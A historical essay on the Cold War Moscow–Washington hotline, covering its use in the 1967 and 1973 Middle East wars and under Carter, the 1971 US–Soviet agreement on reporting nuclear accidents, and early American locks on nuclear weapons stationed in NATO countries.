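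Documents reposted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* record Washington's response. At 10:15 a.m. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, telephoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires to say that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kohler did not yet know who had attacked the ship. Half an hour later the Pentagon learned from Tel Aviv that Israel had admitted the attack, called it a mistake and apologized. Kohler called the chargé again at 11:00, and around the same time Johnson approved a hotline message to Kosygin. It left at 11:17 and reached Moscow at 11:24. Johnson wrote that investigation was the "sole purpose" of the flight and asked Kosygin to inform the proper parties. At 12:23 p.m. Washington had Kosygin's reply that he had passed the message to President Nasser of Egypt.

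In about an hour, Johnson had explained a suspicious military movement and knew that both Moscow and Cairo had his explanation. His adviser Walt Rostow told him this was one reason for having the link. Thompson called it the right way to use the line and thought it made a big impression on the Russians. A State Department official had telephoned the same news to the Soviet embassy an hour earlier, but the embassy would have had to cable Moscow, and a chargé's report of a phone call carries less weight than a letter from the president.

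Johnson's message was less accurate than its reputation suggests. It gave investigation as the pilots' only task, but the fleet commander had authorized them to destroy the attackers if necessary. He had also recalled the strikes at 10:40, more than half an hour before the message was sent. Johnson probably did not know about the recall, since the State Department did not report it to its Moscow embassy until 11:36. Neither error did any harm, because the aircraft turned back without firing on anyone. Kosygin made the smaller mistake of taking *Liberty* for a class of ship. He referred to a "Liberty Type Ship", which Kohler had to correct.

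Johnson's explanation to Kosygin also depended on Israel admitting that it had attacked the ship. Without that admission, Johnson could have said where the aircraft were going but not who had torpedoed the ship, and some of his officers might have suspected Egypt or the Soviet Union. Rusk told the Israeli ambassador that Israel's quick admission might by itself have avoided very serious consequences.

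### Threats and the Sixth Fleet: 10 June

By 10 June Israel was defeating Syria, and Kosygin's tone had changed. Six messages passed that morning (Washington time, according to the State Department).

| Sent | From | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | Unless Israel stops within hours, the Soviet Union will act on its own, with military force if necessary |
| 9:39 a.m. | Johnson | The United States is pressing Israel, which appears to be complying |
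| 9:44 a.m. | Kosygin | Israel is still advancing on Damascus, and action cannot wait |
| 10:58 a.m. | Johnson | Israel has accepted the UN's cease-fire arrangements |
| 11:31 a.m. | Kosygin | He wants to stay in contact on the matter |
| 11:58 a.m. | Johnson | He hopes they can now work for a lasting peace |

In the first message, Kosygin warned that Soviet action "may bring us into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson received the translation at 9:05, and Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the words "including military". Johnson's advisers were unsure whether Moscow was testing them or meant to send troops, and some worried that a polite answer would look like a retreat. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, later said he had never heard such low voices in a meeting of that kind.

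While Johnson was out of the room, McNamara suggested turning the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. According to Helms's account, which the White House aide Harold Saunders wrote down in *Memorandum for the Record*, Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines were following the fleet and would report the turn to Moscow at once. Johnson came back, heard the proposal and told McNamara to go ahead. In his messages to Kosygin he stayed calm and made no threats of his own.

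On 8 June Johnson explained the aircraft so that Moscow would not see them as a threat, but on 10 June he let Soviet submarines discover the ships because he wanted Moscow to see a threat. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* credits the hotline with preventing misunderstanding of American fleet movements in 1967, but that is a fair description only of what happened on 8 June.

The fleet probably did not affect the Soviet decision. Simon and Simon, citing the historians Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez, note that the order went out too late to influence Moscow. By then, Israel was finishing its conquest of the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Johnson's government was also pressing Israel to stop, and Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach had left the meeting early to call in the Israeli ambassador.

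The hotline also did not settle the main factual question that morning, whether the Israelis were still advancing. The United States had no diplomats left in Damascus, so Helms tried to find out through friendly governments that did. Johnson told Kosygin that Israel seemed to be complying, though most of the people around Johnson thought it probably was not. Kosygin, who could reach the Syrians directly, contradicted him. According to the time stamps, Kosygin's reply left five minutes after Johnson's message, which gave him very little time to read it, consult anyone and write. The tension eased after the televised Security Council debate showed that Israel had accepted the UN's arrangements. Johnson's adviser McGeorge Bundy put the news into the next hotline message.

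McNamara later summed up Kosygin's threat as "if you want war, you will get war". Miller relies partly on that account when he concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at one critical moment. The paraphrase is harsher than Kosygin's message, which tied the threat to one demand, that Israel stop, and also asked for Johnson's views. But Miller is right that the Soviet leaders threatened war over a line meant to prevent it. They could have sent the same threat through an embassy, but the hotline delivered it faster and left Johnson less time to find out what was happening in Syria.

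### India and Pakistan, 1971

India and Pakistan went to war in December 1971, less than three months after the US and Soviet governments signed the accidents agreement. Washington sided with Pakistan and Moscow with India. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that he and his aide Alexander Haig drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure". Miller remarks that Kissinger reported this without irony.

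Eszter Simon's *Will Moscow-Washington nuclear hotline be put into use again?* gives the hotline more credit, listing the same episode among the regional wars that the hotline helped to keep from becoming global. Both descriptions could be true, because American pressure could have led Moscow to restrain India. But Kissinger's remark is evidence only of what he wanted the message to do. He was not in a good position to know whether it changed any Soviet decision.

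### October 1973

Nixon and Brezhnev exchanged 30 messages in October 1973, the month of the Arab–Israeli war. Simon and Simon traced the route of each one and found that 22 went through diplomatic channels and only eight by hotline. Even so, popular accounts often treat the war as the hotline's second great success.

Nixon and Brezhnev first used the hotline more than two weeks into the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. On 6 October, when the Americans learned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack Israel, Secretary of State Kissinger suggested that Dobrynin contact Moscow over the hotline to show that he had nothing to hide. Dobrynin preferred to telephone through the White House switchboard. Simon and Simon interpret this as respect for a channel that belonged to the leaders. For the next two weeks Nixon and Brezhnev used the ordinary channels, which by then were faster.

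| October 1973 | Subject | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 6–22 | Appeals for restraint, then terms of a cease-fire | Diplomatic channels |
| 23 | Israel's failure to observe the cease-fire (five messages) | Hotline |
| 24 | Brezhnev proposes a joint peacekeeping force and says he may send troops alone | Soviet embassy in Washington |
| 25 | Nixon's reply, after about eight hours | Diplomatic channels |
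| 26–27 | The American alert, and supplies for Egypt's trapped Third Army (three messages) | Hotline |

Brezhnev used the hotline on 23 October because Israel was still fighting after a cease-fire that he and Kissinger had negotiated in Moscow. He wrote that Nixon would know better than he did why Israel had been allowed this "treachery". Nixon promised that the United States would not let their settlement collapse, and he agreed to a second Security Council resolution. The exchange combined bargaining with strong reproach, and it seemed to work for a day.

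The most dangerous exchange, on the night of 24 October, did not go over the hotline. Brezhnev's proposal to send troops reached Kissinger through the Soviet embassy. The Americans read it as an ultimatum and raised their forces to DEFCON 3, on a scale where 1 is the highest readiness. Nobody in Washington used the hotline to explain the alert. On the 26th, in his first hotline message for three days, Brezhnev complained about the alert and said it had surprised him. The CIA analysts of 1961 had advised announcing such an alert over a direct line. The American government had that line by 1973 but did not follow the advice, perhaps because it wanted the alert to frighten the Soviets.

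The last three messages were more constructive. Brezhnev asked Nixon to honour his promises. Nixon answered at 1 a.m. on 27 October that he would pass on the request to let supplies through to the Egyptian army, and seven hours later he reported that Israel had let a convoy pass. The fighting was nearly over by then, but the next day Brezhnev wrote, outside the hotline, of a "crisis of confidence" between them.

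### Carter, Brezhnev and Afghanistan

President Jimmy Carter used the hotline more freely than anyone before him. *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024) identifies six exchanges between him and Brezhnev, all started by Carter, with ten or possibly twelve messages in total. The first, on 4 March 1977, concerned the SALT II arms talks rather than a crisis. Carter had read a briefing that described the hotline as an emergency channel, but Brezhnev had just sent him an angry letter and he wanted to improve the tone of their conversation. Brezhnev answered more politely, through the ordinary channels, and Soviet officials privately asked the Americans not to use the hotline that way again.

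In October 1978 Carter and Brezhnev asked each other to restrain their allies in Lebanon's civil war, and both wrote cordially. The other exchanges went worse. When China invaded Vietnam in February 1979, shortly after the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping visited Washington, Carter wanted to assure Brezhnev that he had not colluded in the attack, but his message did not mention collusion and instead appealed for restraint. Brezhnev replied that Carter should take that up with the Chinese. In September Carter objected to a Soviet brigade in Cuba, which had been there since 1962. Brezhnev called the story contrived and refused to discuss withdrawal.

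Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 29 December Carter wrote over the hotline that the invasion was a clear threat to peace. He demanded a prompt withdrawal and warned that relations would suffer throughout the world. He described it as the toughest message of his presidency. Brezhnev answered the same day that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. He also asked whether Carter had consulted Moscow before massing naval forces near Iran. Carter noted in the margin of the reply that the leaders who had supposedly "requested" the troops had been assassinated. He then criticized the reply on television.

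Carter could have protested the invasion of Afghanistan through an ambassador, and his choice of the hotline mainly showed how seriously he took it. The exchange cleared up no misunderstanding, since Carter already knew that the troops were there and Brezhnev already knew that Carter would object. Neither leader offered the other anything. A year later, when Soviet forces were threatening Poland, Carter used the hotline to warn Brezhnev against intervening and to tell him that a public statement would follow. Brezhnev did not reply. Carter had lost the election a month before, and Simon and Simon think that Brezhnev had answered Carter's earlier messages mainly to preserve the hotline for a later crisis.

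### What the known uses have in common

Eszter Simon counts about 18 uses of the hotline during the Cold War. Nearly all the documented uses concerned a dispute over a third country, and in several an ally or client was fighting. The others were mostly ordinary diplomacy, such as Carter's SALT message and a 15-page handwritten letter that Mikhail Gorbachev sent to Ronald Reagan in 1986, or complaints, such as Barack Obama's in 2016 about Russian interference in the American election.

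Few of the known hotline messages concern nuclear accidents, one of the planners' main worries. Simon mentions one possible case, from 1984, in which a message from Moscow kept Washington from misreading a stray Soviet missile over the Barents Sea, but she gives it a single sentence and does not describe the message. Brezhnev wrote to Carter about an American false alarm in 1979, apparently through another channel, since the letter is not among the hotline messages that Simon and Simon list. The best-documented use for something like an accident is still the *Liberty* message, which concerned a mistaken attack with conventional weapons by a third country.

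This pattern comes from an incomplete record. Few Soviet documents are available, and the American files open to historians end with the Cold War. Some messages about accidents may still be secret. It is easier to establish when leaders did not use the line. Neither side used it as war approached in May 1967 or during the night of the 1973 alert, and the Institute for Security and Technology found no public sign of its use in the war in Ukraine.

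### A wire or a gesture of trust

Miller thinks the hotline's effect depends on what leaders choose to send, which can be reassurance, pressure or lies. He adds that speed can do harm when a vague answer would let someone back down without humiliation. Leaders who message each other directly can also bypass most of the officials and intelligence reports they would normally consult. He still thinks the hotline is worth having as insurance for the rare occasion when nothing else will do.

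Simon and Simon think that this misses what made the hotline special. They point out that ordinary diplomatic communications were just as fast by the late 1960s, yet leaders kept using the hotline. They explain this with the sociological idea of altercasting, in which one person changes his own behaviour to draw another into a matching role. Both governments associated the link with the wish to avoid nuclear war, so a leader who used it was behaving as if he trusted his rival and inviting the same in return. In their account, this works only if both leaders see a crisis, keep the exchange private and between themselves, and do not already trust each other. The trust lasts for the crisis at most, and it ends sooner if actions keep contradicting words, as Israel's advance did in both wars.

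Simon and Simon's best evidence is the change in Kosygin's behaviour. In May 1967 he delayed, made accusations and issued threats, but on 5 June he wrote about the common duty of the great powers. However, the war had begun that morning and his allies were losing. He needed Johnson to restrain Israel, which is enough to explain a polite letter on any channel. The theory's conditions also make it hard to test, because two leaders who agree that they are in a dangerous crisis, and who write privately to end it, are likely to cooperate with or without a hotline. Simon and Simon acknowledge that they chose two crises that ended well, and they do not present the hotline as the only reason for either outcome.

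The Carter exchanges fit both views. Simon and Simon find that the link did not produce trust outside a superpower emergency, and that each angry message made the next one easier to send. Miller would expect hostile messages to have hostile effects. But the exchanges contradict Eszter Simon's later claim that every use of the hotline was conciliatory. Her study with Agnes Simon describes Carter's Afghanistan message as an act of vengeance.

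A comparison of the 1967 and 1973 Middle East wars gives some support to the idea that the channel itself matters. Moscow threatened to intervene in both. In 1967 Kosygin made the threat over the hotline, and Johnson read it with his advisers and replied calmly within 35 minutes. In 1973 Brezhnev's threat went through the embassy to Kissinger, and the Americans put their forces on alert and took about eight hours to answer. Simon and Simon suggest that Nixon, who trusted Brezhnev, would have read the letter differently from Kissinger, who did not. That is plausible, but Nixon was also distracted by Watergate, and Johnson had moved a fleet in 1967 while writing his calm reply.

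## What the 1971 agreement required each side to report

The 1963 memorandum did not require either government to send messages over the hotline. The accidents agreement of 30 September 1971 changed that, at least on paper. In its nine articles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of certain nuclear incidents and made the hotline the main channel for urgent reports. They also agreed to maintain their safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use of nuclear weapons (Article 1) and to announce some missile launches in advance (Article 4).

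### What the Soviet delegation wanted

The agreement came out of SALT, which mainly aimed to limit long-range missiles and anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. Gerard Smith, who had proposed a direct link while at the State Department, now ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation. Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), early conversations alongside the main talks showed that both delegations were worried about accidental war. They set up one working group on the hotline and another on exchanging information after a nuclear incident.

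In Vienna in April 1970, Semenov went beyond an exchange of information and asked for "organizational and technical measures", some joint and some separate, to prevent accidental and unauthorized launches. The notes to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970) quote the telegram that reported this to Washington. Semenov also wanted the two governments to agree on what to do if such a launch happened, and on how to keep a provocative attack by a third country from starting a war. His only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol, which would have restricted how both navies operated. The agreement contains nothing like it. His wording survived in Article 1, where each government promises to maintain its "organizational and technical arrangements".

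The talks on accidents continued while relations were strained. American troops entered Cambodia at the end of April, and on 6 May the Soviet delegation harshly criticized the American proposals. Smith told President Nixon that the Kremlin must at least have been tempted to suspend SALT. He saw the criticism as partly a standard negotiating ploy, and planned to present American views on accidents, unauthorized launches and provocative attacks the following week.

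### An argument about launch on warning

Smith began that statement, on 12 May, by citing a remark Semenov had made two weeks earlier while arguing against missiles with several warheads. Semenov had said that missile silos might be empty by the time an attack reached them, because early-warning systems would have allowed the missiles to launch first. Strategists call this launch on warning, a policy of firing as soon as sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed.

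*The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* (Lambert, 1973) uses the American delegation's telegrams to trace the argument that followed. Smith asked whether Semenov meant that a government should launch its missiles on a "possibly fallible reading of signals", and said such a plan was hardly consistent with a real concern about accidental launch. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, advised Semenov not to answer at once. Ogarkov later complained privately to his American counterpart, General Royal Allison, that a military man should not have needed to ask, and claimed that Soviet forces had taken the doctrine from American manuals.

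The Americans concluded that Moscow might believe the United States already planned to launch on warning. They thought Soviet uncertainty might have some deterrent value, but a mistaken belief could also be dangerous, so they decided to correct it. On 19 May Smith quoted Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who had called launch on warning "a very dangerous strategy". Smith said he would welcome a similar Soviet statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification but did not make such a statement. A Soviet diplomat later told two members of the American delegation that his side considered the question closed.

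The 1971 agreement requires each government to report suspicious objects on its warning systems, but it does not restrict what either may do while waiting for an explanation. This omission is important because a false alarm is most dangerous when the government that receives it intends to fire before the supposed warheads arrive.

### Joint action against a third country

Semenov's third concern, a provocative attack by another country, was reasonable. If a single missile of unknown origin destroyed a Soviet or American city, the victim might wrongly blame the other superpower and retaliate. By early July 1970, Semenov had handed Smith a note at a concert proposing a remedy that went much further than identifying the attacker. Kissinger raised the note with Dobrynin on 9 July. According to the State Department's record of their conversation, Kissinger said it seemed almost to suggest a US–Soviet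 alliance against countries that committed provocative acts.

China was the obvious candidate for a third-country attack. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the Ussuri River in March 1969, and on 24 April 1970, shortly after the Vienna round began, China launched its first satellite on a rocket derived from a long-range missile. In June 1970 Kissinger reported to Nixon that the Soviet idea of a limited agreement was to restrict ABMs to defence against third-country attacks. According to the source notes in the U.S. Department of State's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, Nixon underlined the passage and wrote beside it "very significant! China."

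Joining such an arrangement would have made the United States a Soviet partner against a country with which Nixon hoped to improve relations. It would also have worried Britain and France, since a general promise to act against third countries could apply to any country with nuclear weapons.

Kissinger told Dobrynin that the technical means of notification should not present "any undue problem", but that the Soviet ideas for cooperation would significantly change the international order. Dobrynin quickly replied that Moscow would drop the clause if Washington objected. He said the delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording and that he had doubted it himself, because he feared people would read too much into it. But he added that an agreement on provocative attack was what mattered politically to the Soviet Union, which suggests that he was more willing to give up the wording than the idea.

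The Americans phrased their refusal more softly than the final text implies. Kissinger said that Nixon had read the note with the greatest care and thought such a political matter belonged at a higher level than SALT. Kissinger linked it to a procedure he had suggested in April for settling fundamental issues between the two governments, but Dobrynin evaded the suggestion. The Americans had been even more guarded in Vienna. Lambert found that Washington had ordered changes to Smith's statement of 12 May so that nobody could take it as an offer to build joint systems against accidental or unauthorized launch.

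A year to the day after his talk with Dobrynin, Kissinger arrived in Beijing on the secret visit that opened American relations with China. The agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed that September contains no promise of joint action. In the preamble, the two governments even state that reducing the risk of nuclear war is "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country". Including that sentence required no concession from either government, and both could show it to their allies and to China.

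### Signing without waiting for SALT

In July 1970 Kissinger told Dobrynin that Nixon would not split a SALT agreement into parts. The United States wanted to limit offensive missiles and ABMs together, and was also willing in principle to discuss accidental war. Dobrynin asked why they should not settle for a partial accord, and Kissinger said that was impossible. He worried that limiting ABMs alone would leave American missiles exposed to a Soviet first strike.

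By the summer of 1971 the working groups had settled the main issues, but the arms limits remained unfinished. A directive of 4 August, in the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), authorized Smith to tell the Soviet delegation that the United States would conclude the accidents agreement without waiting for the rest of SALT. He could initial the text once Washington had approved it. He was also to ask the Soviets for their views on when to sign, and make clear that the United States had to consult its allies and Congress first. Nixon kept the final decision on timing and publicity.

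The directive called for an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without a Senate vote. The two governments signed it less than two months later, and it took effect that day. The first SALT arms limits followed in May 1972.

Kissinger's objection to a partial accord applied much less to this agreement. An ABM limit on its own would have changed the military balance, but a promise to report accidents removed no missiles from either side, so Nixon could sign it without weakening his position on Soviet offensive weapons. The two governments had separated the hotline from a stalled disarmament package in the same way eight years earlier.

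### The reporting duties

Three articles cover incidents, and Article 6 names the channel. The agreement defines none of its terms.

| Article | Trigger | Duty | Channel | Left to each government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | An accidental, unauthorized or other unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war | Notify immediately; the weapon's owner must try to make it harmless or destroy it | Hotline, if urgent | Whether the risk exists, and what to say |
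| 3 | Unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if they could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries | Notify immediately | Hotline, if urgent | Whether the risk exists, and what to say |
| 5 | Other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents | Act so as to reduce the chance of misinterpretation | Hotline, if urgent; otherwise any channel | How to act, and whether to inform the other side or ask it for information |

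Article 2 covers accidents in the everyday sense. It would apply to a missile that launched because of a fault, or to a warhead that a rebellious officer set off. "Possible detonation" covers both an explosion that may have been nuclear and a damaged weapon that may still explode. The duty to notify falls on both governments, whoever owns the weapon. If a Soviet warhead exploded by accident in Siberia and American sensors recorded a blast that nobody in Washington could explain, each government might have to notify the other.

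Only the weapon's owner must "make every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. For a bomb in a wrecked aircraft, that means sending a disposal team. For a missile already in flight, the United States could do little to keep this promise, because its operational missiles carried no device that would have let their crews destroy them after launch.

Article 3 contains the most unusual duty, which falls on the government that detects unidentified objects. If American radar operators detect what may be Soviet missiles, and their government thinks the sighting could lead to war, it must immediately tell Moscow, the suspected attacker. If the attack is real, Soviet leaders learn from the message that the United States has noticed, and they get some idea of how well American radar works. But if the objects are harmless, Soviet leaders learn why American forces may be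 going on alert, and they can check whether anything of their own is in the air.

Harmless objects could cause false alarms in early-warning systems. In October 1960 the new radar at Thule picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported them as missiles. Article 3 also requires notification of "signs" of interference, so a government cannot wait until it has proved the cause. The loss of contact with Thule in November 1961 would probably have qualified, even though the cause turned out to be an overheated motor. The summary reproduced by FAS lists unidentified objects among the events that require notification but omits interference.

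An exchange under Article 3 would have to be quick. At the speeds the Pentagon reported in 1977, sending and translating a message took about a quarter of an hour, so a question and its answer would take about as long as an intercontinental missile's flight. Very short messages could be translated faster, but officers would first have to notice the objects and the president would have to approve a text. If a message only asked "Are these yours?", the answer could easily come too late. As the CIA analysts had seen in 1961, it would be more useful to say what the radar had shown and how American forces were responding.

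Article 5 covers the remaining unexplained incidents and makes reporting optional. Each government "may" inform the other or request information when it thinks the danger of war justifies doing so, but neither has to answer a request. Both must act in a way that reduces the chance of misinterpretation, which could mean keeping bombers on the ground or postponing an exercise.

This is also the closest the agreement comes to addressing Semenov's scenario of an attack by a third country. If a bomb of unknown origin exploded, Articles 2 and 5 would give Washington and Moscow reasons to share information and avoid provoking each other, but would not require them to act together against whoever had set it off. The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War went a little further by requiring urgent consultations when a conflict involving other countries seemed to risk nuclear war.

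These three articles mostly do not cover deliberate acts. The American alert of October 1973, for example, was a response to Brezhnev's letter and not to an unexplained nuclear incident, so the agreement did not require Nixon to explain it.

### Who decides that an event is dangerous

Articles 2 and 3 apply only if an event "could create a risk" of nuclear war. Read literally, this could arguably cover nearly any accident with a nuclear weapon, because the event does not have to make war likely. Neither article specifies who decides whether an event qualifies. In practice, the government that knows about the event has to decide, because the other government cannot contest a judgement about an event it doesn't know about.

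The government that detects the objects has to consider both the danger that it will mistake a harmless event for an attack and the danger that its rival will. It can judge the first danger fairly well. Once its officers have traced an alarm to a faulty circuit, it is natural for them to conclude that the risk has passed and no message is due. An alarm that frightens a command post for eight minutes may therefore go unreported, even though it was the kind of event that Article 3 describes while it lasted. The word "immediately" should prevent this, since the duty begins when the objects appear. But the officers on duty will spend the first few minutes trying to identify the objects, and once they have, they will no longer see a reason to send a message.

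A government finds it harder to judge the danger that its rival will misread the event, because that depends on what the rival has seen. During the Thule alert of 1961, a Soviet observer could have seen American bombers preparing to take off for no apparent reason. American commanders could have resolved their own doubts and still not known whether the preparations had raised doubts among the Soviets. A government in that position has good reason to report, but the agreement does not require it to.

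This discretion has some merit, because warning systems regularly detect satellites, debris and natural phenomena. A rule that required a message about every doubtful object would have filled the hotline with routine reports, and the recipients might have stopped treating each message as urgent. It would also have kept each side informed of the other's technical weaknesses, which a government could have used to plan an attack or embarrass its rival. The negotiators needed some threshold and chose one that depends on opinion, though they could have chosen one that was easier to check, such as any alarm that led commanders to change the readiness of their forces.

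### No inspection, penalties or deadlines

Neither government could check whether the other was reporting what it should. The agreement gives neither the right to visit a crash site, question the operators of a warning system or examine their records. The SALT agreements of 1972 did not provide for visits either, but satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction. Satellites could not detect a false alarm inside a bunker, so if a government said nothing about one, its rival would normally learn of it only through spies or the press, perhaps years later.

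The agreement sets no penalties for failing to report and no procedure for resolving complaints. Article 7 provides only for consultations "as mutually agreed", so either government could decline to discuss a particular case. The text sets no deadline in minutes or hours. It does not specify what a message must contain, or require a government that has sent a first warning to follow it with an explanation. It also does not require the recipient to keep a report confidential, so a government that admitted a serious mistake had to rely on its rival's goodwill not to make it public.

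The duties therefore depended on self-interest. This works well when a government fears that its rival has seen something alarming, because sending a message is then the easiest way to protect itself. If a Soviet missile had escaped control and flown towards Alaska, Soviet leaders would have wanted to warn Washington with or without a treaty. The agreement was more useful where officials might hesitate. A message saying that American radar had detected possible missiles could otherwise look like an accusation or a threat. The agreement made sending it the fulfilment of a promise by both sides, and let officials prepare for it in advance. This was worth having, though it would do little to make a government disclose an embarrassing incident that the other side had probably not noticed.

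Stronger terms would also have made an agreement much harder to reach. Inspection of warning centres would have exposed some of the most secret installations in either country. The accidents agreement, like the hotline memorandum, left inspection out. It has no expiry date and no withdrawal clause.

### The Thule crash as a test case

On 21 January 1968, more than three years before the agreement, an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule. Strategic Air Command kept a bomber in the air there to watch the early-warning radar, so that its crew could report what had happened if the base lost contact, as another B-52 crew had done in November 1961. Foam cushions that a crew member had stowed near a heating vent caught fire, smoke filled the cabin, and the crew abandoned the aircraft. Six of the seven men survived. The bomber hit the sea ice about seven miles from the base,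 and the conventional explosives in the bombs went off, scattering plutonium but not causing a nuclear explosion.

Had the agreement been in force, the two governments' duties would have depended on what the bombs did.

| | The crash as it happened | A crash with a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Notify Moscow under Article 2, if Washington judged that the crash could create a risk of nuclear war | Notify Moscow immediately under Article 2, and under Article 3 if there were signs of interference with the radar or its communications |
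| Soviet Union | Nothing, unless its own sensors had detected something alarming; free to ask under Article 5 | Notify Washington if it detected an explosion that it could not explain and that could lead to war; otherwise avoid actions that Washington could misinterpret |

Officials could have disagreed about whether the agreement's wording would have required them to report the actual crash. It was certainly an accident, and it surely involved a possible nuclear detonation, because explosives went off inside four hydrogen bombs. American officials could still have argued in good faith that they did not have to notify Moscow. The crew had reported the fire before bailing out, and the base was still in contact, so nobody in the American command had reason to suspect an attack. The Soviet Union had no early-warning satellites in 1968 and was unlikely to have seen anything it could mistake for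 an attack. A more cautious official could have replied that the United States should be open with Moscow because a bomber loaded with nuclear weapons had just exploded beside the radar used to watch for Soviet missiles.

If Washington had decided to write, a useful message would have given the time and place of the crash and said that there had been no nuclear explosion, that the United States did not suspect anyone, and that it had not alerted its forces. The agreement requires none of these details. A single sentence saying that an aircraft with nuclear weapons had crashed in Greenland would have met the duty to notify, but it might have caused more alarm than it relieved. The Pentagon announced the crash publicly the next day, so a hotline message would mainly have given Moscow earlier notice.

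The duty to make the weapons harmless would have meant little, because they had already broken up by the time anyone reached them. American and Danish workers spent months removing debris and contaminated ice. Denmark, which governed Greenland and did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory, would have had no rights under the agreement, because the two superpowers had made promises only to each other. An accident could also be a catastrophe for an allied country without meeting the test of a risk of nuclear war.

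A crash with a full nuclear explosion would have been harder to interpret. It could have cut off contact with the base and perhaps the radar, and it would have destroyed the bomber whose crew was supposed to report whether there had been an attack. Strategic Air Command would have known that contact had failed, and might have had signs of a nuclear blast at the most important American warning post in the Arctic, but nobody nearby could have reported that the bomb was American. It would naturally have suspected that the Soviet Union had destroyed the radar to hide a larger attack.

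Article 3 would then have required the president to write to the Soviet government, even though he suspected it of an attack. Without assuming that Moscow was innocent, he could have said that the United States had lost contact with Thule, had signs of an explosion there and was putting its bombers on alert until it knew more. Soviet leaders, who knew that they had not attacked, would have had an explanation for the American alert before they decided how to respond.

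A Soviet denial alone would not have been very convincing. Article 5 would also have required the Soviets to avoid actions that looked hostile, and this restraint could have been more persuasive. American radar in Alaska and Britain could have shown that no missiles were following, and intelligence officers could have watched for unusual activity at Soviet bases. A message about Thule would have needed similar independent evidence, as Johnson's assurances to Kosygin did in June 1967, and officers would have had less than half an hour to find it.

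### Later understandings

The two governments created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to oversee the SALT agreements, and they also used it for the consultations that Article 7 allowed. In June 1985 American and Soviet commissioners signed a "common understanding" on the accidents agreement and another on the ABM Treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*, the United States announced the signing in Geneva at the end of a two-month session. An Arms Control and Disarmament Agency official said the two documents "break no new ground". The only clarification the official described concerned terms in the ABM Treaty.

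The newspaper's report does not mention standard formats for accident messages, which would have addressed a practical weakness of the 1971 text. A form with spaces for the time, the place, the type of weapon and the state of alert would have reduced drafting and translation work and made it harder to send a message that was accurate but useless. The report also does not mention nuclear terrorism, which the original wording partly covers. Article 2 applies to an unexplained incident involving "a nuclear weapon", whoever has it, so a government that learned of a bomb in terrorist hands might have had to warn the other. But the duty to make the bomb harmless falls on the government "whose nuclear weapon is involved". If the terrorists had built the bomb themselves or stolen it from a third country, neither Washington nor Moscow would have had that duty.

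## Safeguards against unauthorized use and how they were shared

Under Article 1 of the accidents agreement, each government undertakes "to maintain and to improve, as it deems necessary" its existing arrangements to prevent accidental or unauthorized use of the weapons under its control. The agreement's reporting duties begin once something has gone wrong.

This is a weak promise. The article names no device, sets no minimum standard and, like the rest of the agreement, provides for no inspection. A government could comply without changing its safeguards if it decided they needed no improvement. The words "under its control" arguably exclude a stolen bomb. But the loose wording suited two armed forces that controlled their weapons in different ways.

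### Kennedy's order of June 1962

The United States first developed locks for its nuclear weapons because it had weak control over those stationed with allies. By 1960 it had placed nuclear weapons in several NATO countries, where allied crews would fire many of them in a war and American soldiers were supposed to keep custody until then. At an airfield in West Germany, inspectors found a fighter ready for take-off with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a fully operational nuclear bomb, guarded by an 18-year-old American with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he suddenly left, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

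Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements for supplying nuclear weapons to allies conformed to American law. According to the National Security Archive, he and Bundy stopped sending the weapons until plans for locks were under way. On 29 May 1962 his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him the memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, each harder than the last: stop a single deranged person, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat, and make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. He thought existing precautions dealt at least partly with the first. No available lock could fully achieve the last, because a thief might work around it unless the weapon destroyed itself first.

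Wiesner also gave Kennedy five programmes to choose from.

| Option | Weapons covered | Total cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy; bombs for allied aircraft on alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| 3 | All weapons for allied forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
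| 4 | Option 3, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except those based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| 5 | Option 4, plus American weapons in Britain and on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

On 6 June Kennedy chose the fifth option. Locking only the weapons that allies would fire would have cost less than half as much, so he evidently did not think that allies were the only risk.

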